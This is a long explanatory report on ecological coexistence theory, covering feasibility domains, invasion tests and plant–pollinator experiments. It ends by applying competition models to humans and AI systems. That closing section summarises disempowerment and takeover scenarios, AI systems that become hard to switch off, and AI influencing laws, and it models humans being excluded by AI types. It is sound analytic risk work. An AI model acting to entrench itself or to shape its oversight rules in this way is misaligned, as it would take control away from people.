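The theory changes what limiting similarity means. Barabás and colleagues found a minimum difference between competitors by tying growth rates to the same trait that sets competition. Meszéna and colleagues let growth rates vary freely and find no absolute minimum. Instead, the range of growth rates that allows coexistence narrows steadily as competitors become more similar. In the earlier example of species along a resource spectrum, competitors whose niche centres lie only 0.1 apart can coexist if their fitnesses match to within 0.25%, but so close a match would be a coincidence. In an extreme case, a 1979 model by Jonathan Roughgarden, a continuous range of types coexists. Meszéna and colleagues show that the slightest change to the model generally destroys this coexistence.

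Meszéna's group now calls the principle weak limiting similarity. In *Competitive exclusion and evolution*, the group accepts Mark McPeek's point that species differing only in neutral traits could in theory occur together. But they argue that competition would make species neutral only under highly restrictive conditions, so neutrality is unlikely to explain why near-identical species have lived side by side for a long time.

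## How well does the structural approach hold up in data and under criticism?

The structural approach describes well what a set of measured interactions allows. Its record of prediction is weaker, mainly because its best-known applications calculate the room for coexistence from fitted interactions without checking which species survive. The main objections all have replies, but most of the replies need extra data.

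### Trios and quartets of annual plants

Saavedra and colleagues applied their measures to 18 species of annual plants from serpentine soils in California. In an earlier garden experiment, some of the team had planted each species at a range of densities, sown individuals of all the species among them, and recorded how seed output changed with crowding. They used these results to estimate the interaction coefficients for each pair. They also measured germination, the survival of ungerminated seeds in the soil, and seed output without competitors.

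Saavedra and colleagues used these numbers to build every possible trio and quartet. They kept those with a D-stable interaction matrix, meaning that the community returns to any feasible equilibrium after a small disturbance, whatever the growth rates. Only 27% of trios and 6% of quartets met this condition. For each of these, they compared the community's feasibility domain with the region of growth rates at which every pair could coexist in isolation.

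| Position of the community's domain | 138 trios | 81 quartets |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly inside the region where all pairs coexist | 8% (11 trios) | 0% |
| Partly inside it | 80% | 63% |
| Wholly outside it | 13% | 37% |

In 92% of the trios, some growth rates give all three species a feasible equilibrium even though at least one pair could not coexist alone. An ecologist can't use the ordinary invasion test at those growth rates. The most common overlap was close to zero, and overlap exceeded 0.9 in only about 15% of trios and fewer than 5% of quartets.

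Indirect effects therefore often changed which growth rates allow coexistence, but had much less effect on the size of that range. The community's domain was usually about the same size as the pairs' region, and was larger only slightly more often than smaller. Saavedra and colleagues conclude that indirect effects were almost as likely to harm coexistence as to help it. This counts against the idea that chains of competition generally hold diverse communities together, at least among these plants.

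The study doesn't show that any of these trios would coexist in a real garden, because it maps the growth rates that would allow coexistence but doesn't test the prediction on trios grown together. It also assumes that the coefficients measured in pairs stay the same when more species are present. Overlap drops from trios to quartets partly because a quartet contains six pairs and a trio only three, so more conditions must be met for every pair to coexist.

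### Tests in cages and in the field

In *Experimental evidence of the importance of multitrophic structure for species persistence*, Bartomeus, Saavedra and colleagues (2021) applied the structural approach to a small community of plants and pollinators. They set up 17 sealed cages with radish, tomato and field bean, and added different combinations of bumblebees, mason bees and green bottle flies. They counted the seeds of 836 plants and the offspring of the pollinators, and fitted a Lotka–Volterra model to the results.

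They used the fitted interactions among the plants to calculate the average probability that a species persists if its growth rate and its competitors' are drawn at random. For three species, this is the cube root of Ω, the share of combinations of positive growth rates that are feasible. Taking the root makes it easier to compare communities with different numbers of species.

| Condition | Average persistence probability of a plant | Ω |
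|---|---|---|
| No pollinators | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Pollinators present | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Pollinators present, bumblebees kept off radish | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The increase comes from changes in how the plants affect one another. Field bean, for example, harmed tomato without pollinators but helped it when they were present. Bartomeus and colleagues suggest that beans add nitrogen to the soil, and that tomatoes may be able to use it fully only when pollinators allow them to set more seed.

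Bartomeus and colleagues covered radish flowers with a mesh that kept bumblebees out but let smaller insects through. Across all six species, the average persistence probability barely changed (0.24 to 0.25). But radish and bumblebees each became less likely to persist, while the other four species became more likely to. The mean change per species was 27%. When they instead deleted the same link on the computer and left the rest of the matrix unchanged, the mean change was only 2%.

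All of these probabilities are model estimates. The experiment covered a single generation, with only one replicate per treatment for the pollinators, so it could not show whether the species with high probabilities persist. It does show that the plants' feasibility domain depends heavily on whether pollinators are present.

Field records of 12 separate plant–pollinator communities over six years provide a more direct check. Pollinators that the structural approach predicted would tolerate a wider range of environmental change had more persistent populations. The communities that persisted also tended to occupy larger habitat patches, which could itself help populations last, so the structure of the interactions may not fully explain their persistence.

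*Structural stability estimated through critical perturbation determines evolutionary persistence* links structural stability to long-term persistence, but only in simulated ecosystems of mutualists. *Time-varying ecological interactions characterise equilibrium and stability* describes how the structural approach can fail. With some data, the fitted equations give results that make no ecological sense, which the paper takes to mean that the feasibility assumption doesn't hold for those data.

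### Feasible but unstable communities

Ω measures feasibility, but a feasible equilibrium may be unstable. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the version of the community that collapses has the larger Ω. The usual reply is to check stability first and calculate Ω only for matrices that pass. Saavedra and colleagues note that matrices derived from niche overlap always pass. Grilli and colleagues used a similar check on large random communities and found that it excluded very few combinations of parameters.

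Among the annual plants, however, the stability filter removed nearly three quarters of the trios and 94% of the quartets. Some of those communities may still be stable, because a matrix fails if any feasible equilibrium is unstable, even if equilibria at other growth rates are stable. Saavedra and colleagues got qualitatively the same results without the filter, but the high failure rate means that ecologists can't assume a small community is stable.

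*Strata of Ecological Coexistence via Grassmannians* (2025) expresses the exact conditions for a feasible and stable equilibrium as a set of polynomial inequalities, but reports that they are too complex to give immediate insight beyond two species. It also gives a simple necessary condition, that the determinant of the interaction matrix must be positive. This condition can only rule communities out. For example, the rock-paper-scissors community that collapses still meets it, with a determinant of about 3.5.

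*Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) proves that eleven four-species networks of ecological interactions can never have a stable equilibrium with all species present, whatever the strengths of the interactions. Four competitors that can each grow alone are not among these networks, because they can always coexist if competition between them is weak enough. For competitors, the question is therefore which interaction strengths allow stability.

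### Coexistence without a steady state

Some species coexist only because conditions keep changing. In 1961, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how dozens of species of phytoplankton (tiny drifting algae) can share a lake that has only a few limiting nutrients. The structural approach would leave them no room under constant conditions, because the feasibility domain collapses when species outnumber limiting factors. Johnson and Hastings describe two ways in which fluctuations can solve the puzzle:

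- Under relative nonlinearity, some species do better when a resource varies a lot and others when it is steady. In theory, the number of species that can coexist this way grows with the square of the number of resources.
- Under the storage effect, any number of species can coexist in theory.

The structural approach has a partial reply, which follows from averaging the Lotka–Volterra equations over time. If a species neither dies out nor grows without limit, its long-run average per-capita growth rate must be zero. With constant coefficients this gives

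rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × (average abundance of species j)

This is the condition for a feasible equilibrium, with average abundances in place of equilibrium ones. Species that coexist without settling to an equilibrium, for example in permanent cycles, must therefore still have growth rates inside the feasibility domain. The same is true if the growth rates fluctuate, as long as rᵢ stands for their average.

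The reply fails if the coefficients change over time or if growth responds nonlinearly to competitors. For example, if competition is strongest in the years when competitors are most abundant, the average harm is greater than the average coefficient times the average abundance. The storage effect depends on differences of this kind between species, and a calculation that uses only averages misses them.

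In their review of field and laboratory studies, Adler and colleagues found that the storage effect raised a species' invasion growth rate in 69% of 94 observations (95% confidence interval 49% to 84%). The effect was large enough to change the sign of the rate in only 11 observations. Without the contributions of fluctuations, 79% of 62 invasion growth rates were still positive, so fluctuations seem to decide the outcome in a minority of cases. But almost half of the reviewed studies were of grassland or other herbaceous plants, so the review provides little evidence about plankton.

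### Disturbances with a direction

Ω treats every direction of growth rates as equally likely, but real disturbances usually push in particular directions. In the first running example, the two species have equal growth rates and coexist as long as r₁/r₂ is between 0.8 and 2. A drought that halves both growth rates doesn't change the ratio, so both species persist. A disease that cuts only species 1's growth rate by 25% drives it extinct. Ω is 0.275 before either event, so it can't be used to predict which one causes an extinction.

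Bartomeus and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that they had no prior knowledge of how disturbances would change the growth rates. Ecologists who know more can narrow the range of growth rates they consider. *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress Shapes Species Coexistence* counts only positive growth rates, because the species in that experiment could not have negative ones. The environment domain described earlier is a more general way to narrow the range.

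A related objection is that two domains of the same size can have different shapes. *Feasibility and coexistence of large ecological communities*, the journal version of Grilli and colleagues' paper, uses this to explain a long dispute about nestedness, the pattern in which specialists interact with a subset of the generalists' partners. Some simulations suggest that nestedness helps species persist, and others that it makes communities less stable. The results of many of these studies depend on the conditions they start from. If the domain is long in one direction and narrow in another, it can seem large or small depending on the direction of the simulated change.

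Saavedra and colleagues proposed measuring the shape by removing each species in turn, calculating Ω for the remaining species, and taking the variance of the results. The exclusion probabilities described earlier serve a similar purpose and also show which species is most at risk.

### When the environment changes the interactions

The feasibility domain is calculated from a fixed interaction matrix, which can be misleading because the environment often changes the matrix too. In the cage experiment, using mesh to keep bumblebees off radish also changed the other interactions, which is why the real effect was much larger than the simulated one.

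This is a problem for invasion tests too. Johnson and Hastings explain that an invasion growth rate has a clear meaning only if the environment changes much more slowly than the populations. Phytoplankton probably invade a lake within a couple of years, whereas climate change affects them over decades, so an ecologist can reasonably ignore climate change. For a maple tree, the invasion growth rate might take 500,000 years to settle, by which time no model of today's forests would apply.

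One solution is to measure the interactions separately in each environment. *The spatial configuration of biotic interactions shapes coexistence-area relationships* does this for annual plants. For every combination of the species observed in each plot and year, from pairs to the full set, it predicts which would persist. It makes each prediction twice, once with the same coefficients everywhere and once with coefficients that vary by location. This approach requires far more data than estimating a single matrix.

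Another approach is to let the coefficients fluctuate at random. In the running example, species 1 has a feasible equilibrium only while a₁₂ is below 1, so a temporary rise from 0.8 to above 1 would put it on a path to extinction. *Feasibility as a moving target* (2026) calculates how often such events occur. It estimates the average time before a community loses feasibility and gives each species an "escape rate", which ranks the species by how likely they are to cause that loss. The formulas agreed with simulations based on 98 real networks (82 mutualistic networks and 16 food webs).

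The simulations test whether the mathematics is right, but not whether real interactions fluctuate in this way. The cages give some reason to doubt that they do. Bartomeus and colleagues also generated 250 matrices in which the remaining interactions changed at random after the link was lost. For most species, the real change in persistence was in the opposite direction to the average change across these matrices. A model of random fluctuations might therefore work well for ordinary year-to-year variation but badly when a species loses a partner.

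### Coexistence and priority effects under disturbance

Song, Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling the effects of external perturbations on coexistence and priority effects*, compared how disturbances affect pairs that coexist and pairs with priority effects. Both kinds have a cone of growth rates, although the equilibrium is unstable in pairs with priority effects. If the growth rates leave the cone, one species in a coexisting pair dies out, while in a pair with a priority effect the same species wins whichever arrives first.

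Changing the strength of competition has opposite effects on the two kinds of pairs. In the next table, each species limits itself with strength 1 and its competitor with the strength shown, which equals their niche overlap, ρ.

| Strength of competition between species | r₁/r₂ must lie | Ω | Outcome inside the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | between 0.5 and 2 | 0.41 | Both persist |
| 0.8 | between 0.8 and 1.25 | 0.14 | Both persist |
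| 1.25 | between 0.8 and 1.25 | 0.14 | Priority effect |
| 1.5 | between 0.67 and 1.5 | 0.25 | Priority effect |
| 2 | between 0.5 and 2 | 0.41 | Priority effect |

Suppose a water shortage makes two plants compete more strongly with each other. The cone of growth rates that allow coexistence shrinks at first and reaches zero when the strength of competition is 1. If competition gets stronger still, the cone opens again, but it now contains growth rates at which the order of arrival decides the winner. A community can therefore have a large Ω both when its species coexist easily and when they can hardly coexist at all.

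Song and colleagues report that changes in niche overlap have a stronger effect on the cone under coexistence than under priority effects. In the table, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.5 raises Ω from 0 to 0.41, while raising ρ from 1 to 1.5 raises Ω only to 0.25. This difference depends on measuring changes in ρ as differences rather than ratios, since halving ρ from 1 has the same effect on Ω as doubling it.

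They also describe a trade-off between tolerating changes in growth rates and tolerating changes in competition. For a given niche overlap, a pair best tolerates changes in competition when its fitness ratio is 1, but its cone is widest when its fitness ratio equals the ratio of its growth rates. Both conditions hold only if the two species grow equally fast. The table below compares two pairs with a niche overlap of 0.4, in which species 2 grows twice as fast as species 1.

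| | a₂₁/a₁₁ | a₁₂/a₂₂ | r₂/r₁ must lie | Ω | κ₂/κ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest cone | 0.4 | 0.4 | between 0.4 and 2.5 | 0.52 | 2 |
| Equal fitness | 0.8 | 0.2 | between 0.8 and 5 | 0.44 | 1 |

The pair with the wider cone is closer to losing a species. Its growth-rate ratio is 2, so a rise of 25% takes it to the upper limit, where species 1 dies out. The other pair could survive a rise of 150%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting ratio determines how much disturbance a pair can absorb. The upper limit is also 6.25 times the lower one in both rows, so the first range is wider only as an angle. If disturbances multiply growth rates, the trade-off in the size of the range disappears.

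This affects how to interpret their result for the 18 California plants, where the fitness ratios of most pairs were close to the ratios of their growth rates, both in pairs that coexist and in pairs with priority effects. They concluded that these plants maximize their tolerance to changes in growth rates. But the two ratios are equal whenever both species harm their competitor by the same multiple of the harm they do to themselves, so the finding may only mean that competition among these plants is fairly symmetrical. Song and colleagues also advise caution because some of the pairs do not occur together in the field.

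### Errors in the coefficients

Like Chesson's measures, the feasibility domain depends on fitted coefficients, which ecologists rarely check against independent data. Some of the known errors make the domain look too large. In the earlier example, 10% errors in opposite directions made two species with identical niches seem able to coexist, and they also raise the pair's Ω from 0 to 0.13.

Ecologists can at least report the uncertainty. *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress Shapes Species Coexistence* calculates the widest and narrowest domains consistent with the 95% bounds on its estimates. If a pair's growth rates lie inside even the narrowest domain, random error in the coefficients is unlikely to overturn the prediction of coexistence, but a bias that affects all the estimates in the same direction still could.

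Errors may matter less in large communities. Grilli and colleagues argue that missing a link or mismeasuring one coefficient barely affects how well a large mutualistic network copes with environmental change, because the size of its domain depends mainly on the number of species and the average strength of their interactions. The cage results are consistent with this, as deleting one link on the computer changed persistence by only 2%. The shape of the domain is more sensitive because it depends on the full distribution of interaction strengths. So an ecologist can estimate the total room for coexistence from rough data, but needs accurate coefficients to predict which species will disappear first.

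## Can a competition model describe humans and AI systems at all?

A competition model can describe humans and AI systems as rivals for electricity, land and other resources, but only while law, ownership and the uses of AI stay roughly the same. No published work appears to have applied Chesson's niche and fitness differences, or feasibility domains, to humans and AI. Writers on AI have used natural selection, Gause's exclusion principle and mutualism (a relationship in which both species benefit). Anyone applying Chesson's theory would first have to decide what its terms stand for.

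### What the terms would have to mean

| Term | Humans | One type of AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Number of people, or their share of spending | Copies running at once, or computing power in use |
| Intrinsic growth rate | Births minus deaths when nothing is scarce | Yearly growth in running copies if power, chips and customers were plentiful |
| Self-limitation | Crowding, and the cost of food and housing | Competition among copies for chips, power and customers |
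| Harm to the other | Use of electricity and land, and legal limits on data centres | Dearer electricity and land, and lower wages |

ρ, the fitness ratio and the feasibility domain don't depend on the unit of measurement, so AI can be counted in either copies or gigawatts.

The definition of a type matters more. The theory assumes that members of a species have much the same growth rate and the same effects on others. A data centre can switch its chips from one AI model to another in minutes, so a model's name is a poor way to define a type. A better type might be everything one company runs for one purpose, such as writing software.

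Human population size also fits the consumer-resource model poorly. The model assumes that a species grows faster when it gets more resources, but birth rates have fallen in most countries as incomes rose, so the assumption holds for humans only near subsistence. Measuring humans by their share of spending instead would capture a loss of influence that a headcount misses, but "extinction" would then mean having nothing to spend.

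The limiting factors that humans and AI systems share include electricity, land, capital and paid work. Electricity and land fit the definition easily. Capital fits because money spent on data centres can't also be spent on housing. Paid work is doubtful because AI output can raise incomes and so create demand for other work.

Electricity is the easiest of these to measure. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh, so data centres' share was 1.7%. Their use grew by 17% that year, while total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

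The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand, which means adding about 93 TWh a year. Over the same period, its *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output alone will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year. So AI's use of electricity is growing fast from a small base, while supply is growing too.

A new data centre can raise prices where supply is tight, by forcing investment, and lower them where there is spare capacity, by spreading fixed costs over more customers. The coefficient for AI's effect on humans can therefore be positive or negative, depending on the place.

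For now, AI growth depends heavily on things that people don't need to live. The IEA lists shortages of advanced chips and grid connections, and expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. In Chesson's terms, these shortages are a source of niche difference. Suppose humans and one type of AI compete for energy, and the AI also needs chips. If a share s of the AI's self-limitation comes from chips, the consumer-resource model gives

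ρ = √(1 − s)

With s = 0, the niches are identical and the fitter party excludes the other. With s = 0.5, ρ is 0.71, and the AI would need a fitness advantage above 1.41 to exclude humans. In this model, building more chip factories would raise the AI's fitness without changing ρ, so the AI could still pass that limit.

### Who has described humans and AI as competitors

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and that AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies copy the designs that work best and drop the rest. An AI built into daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to spread, whether or not anyone intended this.

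Most of Hendrycks's argument is about which AIs displace other AIs. His comparison with humans rests on speed, learning and copying. An AI can duplicate itself exactly, while a person takes nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise one. This comparison is about who grows faster, but in Chesson's theory even a large fitness advantage leads to exclusion only if niches overlap enough. The comparison leaves out which resources humans and AIs would share.

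Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from human dependence. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, they argue, partly because they can't run without human workers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI replaces people in these roles, that pressure weakens, and institutions that keep people involved lose out to those that don't. They distinguish two outcomes:

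- In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but steer a shrinking part of the economy.
- In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities.

A model that tracks only population sizes could detect only the absolute kind. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes feedback that a fixed interaction matrix leaves out, in which companies that profit from AI can use the money to change laws and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed people, that dependence would continue to protect them.

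Bardi's *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, comes closest to an ecological argument because it identifies both a shared resource and a niche difference. AIs would run on solar power, so their panels would compete with farms for land. But panels work best in deserts, where few people live. Bardi estimates that 30–40% of ice-free land is bad for solar power and decent for humans, and compares the boundary of this land to a treeline, above which grass escapes the shade of trees. AIs might also move to orbit, where sunlight is about seven times as strong as the average at the best sites on Earth.

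Land is not yet a real constraint. If a solar farm yields an average of 10 watts per square metre of land, generating 950 TWh a year takes about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Jamaica. The world's cropland is about 1,400 times larger. At 17% annual growth, the solar farms would need an equal area in about 45 years. Growth is unlikely to continue at that rate for so long, but a small share of land use today gives little assurance about the distant future.

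### A model of cooperation

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, models humans and AI as mutualists under governance, and says that AI is not literally another species. Each person and each AI system has a level of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI system also has a level of development. A vector x lists all these levels, which change according to

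dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

A = Q + γG + λK − δM

Here b is outside support, and the cubic term stops runaway growth. The matrix A is the sum of self-regulation (Q), governance (G) and conflict (K), minus mutual benefit (M). The Greek letters in the second line are weights.

Chakraborty proves that if A is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), there is exactly one equilibrium and the system reaches it from any starting point. A is positive definite if the smallest eigenvalue of Q + γG + λK exceeds δ times the largest eigenvalue of M, meaning that the weakest restraint outweighs the strongest loop of mutual benefit. Stronger governance makes this condition easier to meet.

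The theorem guarantees stability but not feasibility. Chakraborty calls any equilibrium a "coexistence equilibrium", even one where human viability is negative. Take one human variable and one AI variable, leave out the cubic term, and set

dH/dt = 1 − H − 0.5A

dA/dt = 3 − 0.5H − A

The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5, so the theorem applies, and the system settles at H = −0.67 and A = 3.33, where A is the AI's viability, not the matrix. Chakraborty proves that the levels can't be negative when outside support isn't negative and all the effects between agents are helpful, but those conditions rule out competition. The matrices are also symmetric, so a human and an AI system always affect each other equally, and the equations can't represent an AI that harms people while benefiting from them.

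Chakraborty's simulations use a simpler system with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Out of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a state with little benefit. AI dominated when it was highly developed at the start, much like a priority effect. The theorem's condition rules out more than one end state, so the theorem doesn't cover these simulations. An index of coexistence was 0.99 with moderate governance, 0.32 with none and 0.35 with too much. The parameters were not estimated from real societies, so these numbers only show how the equations behave.

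### Does comparative advantage protect human income?

Paid work is the limiting factor that economists argue about most. Noah Smith makes the optimistic case in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the human gets the job. People have a comparative advantage in work where they give up less value elsewhere than AI would, even if AI is better at everything.

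The argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people, such as computing power. Energy limits both. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their numbers still collapsed because they needed urban land and human care that had become more valuable elsewhere. Smith accepts that if more energy could be turned into more computing power, it might be profitable to starve people to run more AI.

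Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model in which output depends on technology T, labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = T Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Labour includes AI that can do any human job, land is fixed, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow tenfold while technology stays the same, the wage is multiplied by 10⁻ᶜ. It falls by 21% if c is 0.1 and by half if c is 0.3. Better technology can offset this fall, but Barnett expects technology to approach physical limits eventually, while land stays scarce.

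In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people would die and labour would become scarce again. AI removes that floor, since AI workers need only enough income to cover their running costs. The doctor in Smith's example can live on wages only if an hour's pay covers an hour's share of living costs. Comparative advantage guarantees the doctor work but not enough pay to live on, and AI's demand for land and energy can also raise the cost of living.

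Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. People could still live on dividends, welfare or charity, so this is not a forecast of starvation. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone or pay above a given level.

Others disagree about how many people have something to offer alongside AI. In Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, a radiologist leaves the scans to AI and spends the time saved on patients and judgement. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that this kind of argument assumes most workers have knowledge that is hard to replace.

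Despite their titles, Smith and Barnett agree that wages can collapse if people and AI compete for a fixed resource and nothing else limits AI. Smith's AI-specific limit is the chip constraint in the overlap calculation above. The shortages the IEA describes support Smith's argument for the next few years, but investment can relieve a shortage of memory chips, whereas the supply of land is fixed. Barnett's argument therefore becomes stronger over longer periods, unless governments reserve land and energy for people.

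### Which mismatches break the model?

AI systems still need people to pay for them, build their hardware and run their power stations, so at present more humans mean faster AI growth. This only changes the sign of a coefficient. Chesson's ρ is undefined if AI harms humans while humans help AI, but feasibility domains and invasion graphs still work. The model does need two adjustments:

- If AI would shrink without people, its intrinsic growth rate is negative, and a feasibility domain restricted to positive rates would leave out the actual case.
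- The benefits need a ceiling, because Lotka–Volterra mutualists that help each other strongly enough grow without limit.

The larger problem is that the coefficient may change over time. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI will get less help from humans as it replaces workers and then customers, and estimates made today would not reflect that decline.

Faster growth doesn't by itself change whether two species can coexist in the model. When the coefficients are fractions of each party's growth rate, the conditions for coexistence don't contain the intrinsic growth rates. An AI type that copies itself faster, but stops growing at the same electricity price, reaches the same end state sooner. Speed does weaken the long-run test for humans, however. At the 2025 rate, electricity use by AI-focused data centres would double in under two years, while the world's population would take more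 than 70. Several generations of AI could come and go before human numbers respond to the first, so the conditions in the test would never last long enough to matter.

The usual assumption that species take whatever they can reach also fails under property and law. A landowner can gain from AI's demand by renting land to a solar farm, while a tenant next door only faces a higher rent. A model would need at least two human groups, because the same AI helps one and harms the other. Governments also decide who pays for new power lines. As long as the rules stay fixed, property and law only change the model's coefficients. The rules don't always favour people who live nearby. Smith points out that agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving households short.

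People can deliberately change the rules of competition, and AI systems may be able to influence those rules too. A one-off change, such as a tax on data centres, gives a new set of coefficients to analyse. A cap on data centres' total electricity use works like the chip shortage, because it limits AI without limiting people. But a fixed matrix of competition coefficients fails when the parties act on what they expect to happen, for example when AI companies lobby against a cap before it limits them.

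Other models include strategy directly. *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) adds deliberate attacks to the Lotka-Volterra competition equations, which economists already use to study how one technology replaces another. *Serious Games* (2025) suggests treating humans and AI as players in a war of attrition, where each side holds out until its losses outweigh the resource's value to it. Neither approach gives a niche difference or a feasibility domain, but both represent decisions that fixed coefficients leave out.

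## Which formulation best frames whether humans can persist among many AI systems?

The most useful formulation is a one-species version of the structural approach. It describes the conditions that allow humans to persist, whichever AI systems persist alongside them, and how close present conditions are to the edge of that range. The invasion graph is the next most useful. Chesson's pairwise test and his average A are the least useful, because both can give reassuring results while humans are dying out. This ranking matters only where a competition model is a fair first approximation, and such a model may not suit humans and AI at all.

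### An illustrative model

Suppose humans share a limited world with n types of AI system, and all of them follow the Lotka–Volterra model. The numbers are invented to compare the formulations and are not estimates of anything:

- every intrinsic growth rate is 1, and every party limits itself with strength 1;
- humans and each AI type harm each other with strength 0.4;
- AI types harm each other with strength 0.2.

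The consumer-resource model gives these coefficients if, for example, electricity accounts for 80% of humans' self-limitation and 20% of each AI type's. The rest of each AI type's self-limitation comes from running out of its own customers, whom no other type serves. The competition coefficient between two parties is then the square root of the product of their electricity shares, which is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 between humans and an AI type and √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2 between two AI types.

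Without humans, each AI type settles at an abundance of 1/(1 + 0.2(n − 1)). The human invasion growth rate is therefore

1 − 0.4n/(1 + 0.2(n − 1))

which simplifies to (4 − n)/(4 + n).

| AI types | Human invasion growth rate | Human growth rate needed to persist | Human abundance in the long run | Abundance of all AI types together | Stabilization A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
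| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.96 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.42 |
| 5 | −0.11 | 1.11 | 0 | 2.78 | 0.40 |

Humans persist easily alongside one AI type but die out with five. With four, they are exactly on the boundary, and their numbers decline towards zero ever more slowly. Humans die out because the AI types barely limit one another, so each new type raises the total abundance of AI and the total harm to humans, even though the fifth type is no more harmful than the first.

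### Five answers to the same case

Humans pass the pairwise test for coexistence with each AI type. The niche overlap between humans and any AI type is 0.4 and the fitness ratio is 1, well inside the allowed range of 0.4 to 2.5. An AI type would need two and a half times humans' competitive strength to exclude them by itself. The result is the same for one AI type or a thousand, because the test doesn't include the effects of AI types on one another. A regulator who used this test to approve AI types one at a time would approve every one.

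The growth-rate definition of niche and fitness differences shows a decline in humans' fitness difference that the pairwise test misses. As AI types accumulate, humans' niche difference stays at 0.6, but their fitness difference falls from 0 with one AI type to −1.14 with three and −1.78 with five.

With five AI types, Chesson's A is still 0.40. It is the average of six rates: each AI type can invade the others at 0.50, while humans decline at 0.11. In this model A stays positive for any number of AI types, because the human rate counts for less in the average as types are added, but humans die out whenever there are more than four. Chesson's full condition correctly predicts that humans die out with five AI types, because their fitness disadvantage of 0.51 is larger than A. As Barabás and colleagues warned, it would be a mistake to treat A alone as a measure of safety.

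The invasion graph also predicts the correct outcome. In this model a missing AI type can invade any community, so the end state includes every AI type. It includes humans only if their growth rate among all the AI types together is positive. With five types that rate is negative, and the only end state is five AI types without humans. (With these exact values, humans have a growth rate of zero against four AI types, a tie that the theorem excludes. Setting the human growth rate to 0.99 or 1.01 breaks the tie and leads to the same end state.) Because the coefficients are symmetric and meet the sufficient condition for stability, the community reaches this end state from any starting mixture, even if humans were there first.

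Spaak and Schreiber suggest using the graph to follow one species' invasion growth rate as a community assembles. The second column of the table shows this rate for humans. The rate falls with every arrival, starting well before the verdict changes.

The structural approach gives the margin by which the human growth rate can fall before humans die out. With three AI types, that rate must exceed 0.86, so humans could lose just under 14% of their growth rate and survive. With five, they would need to grow 11% faster than they do. Here the human margin equals the invasion growth rate, because both are the human growth rate minus the harm done by the AI types. The structural approach also accounts for changes in the other growth rates. If all three AI types grew 17% faster, humans would die out even if their own growth rate stayed the same.

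### When the number of AI types stops mattering

Write h for the harm that each AI type does to humans and g for the harm that AI types do to one another. The human invasion growth rate is then 1 − hn/(1 + g(n − 1)), which is positive when

(h − g) n < 1 − g

As long as g is below 1, the right-hand side is positive. If AI types limit one another at least as strongly as they limit humans, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so humans can recover from rarity regardless of the number of AI types. If h exceeds g, humans can recover only while n is below (1 − g)/(h − g), which is 4 in the illustrative model.

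The total abundance of AI can't exceed 1/g, however many types there are. With h = 0.4 and g = 0.2, the ceiling is 5 units, which would do twice the harm that human growth can offset. If g is also 0.4, the ceiling is 2.5 units, which human growth can just offset. The human invasion growth rate is then 0.23 with five AI types but only 0.015 with a hundred, so a small disturbance could still remove humans. A lasting margin requires g to be clearly larger than h. At g = 0.6, the human rate never falls below 0.33.

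Humans are at risk when each AI type has its own market but all of them use a resource that humans need more than AI systems do. A shared resource that only AI systems need helps humans persist. Suppose 20% of each AI type's self-limitation comes from electricity, 40% from chips that all AI types need, and 40% from its own customers. Then g is 0.6, h is still 0.4, and with five AI types the human invasion growth rate is +0.41 instead of −0.11. If the chip shortage ended and each type's own market became its main limit, g would return to 0.2 and humans would die out. The current shortages of chips and memory may therefore protect humans, which a comparison of humans with one AI type would not show.

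This result assumes equal growth rates. The coefficients are absolute losses of growth, so a faster-growing AI type settles at a higher abundance. If the AI types grew twice as fast as humans, g would have to be at least twice h for humans to be safe however many AI types there were.

### Asking about one species instead of all of them

The feasibility domain is the set of growth rates at which every species persists, but the question here is only whether humans persist. In the illustrative model, these two conditions differ in several ways.

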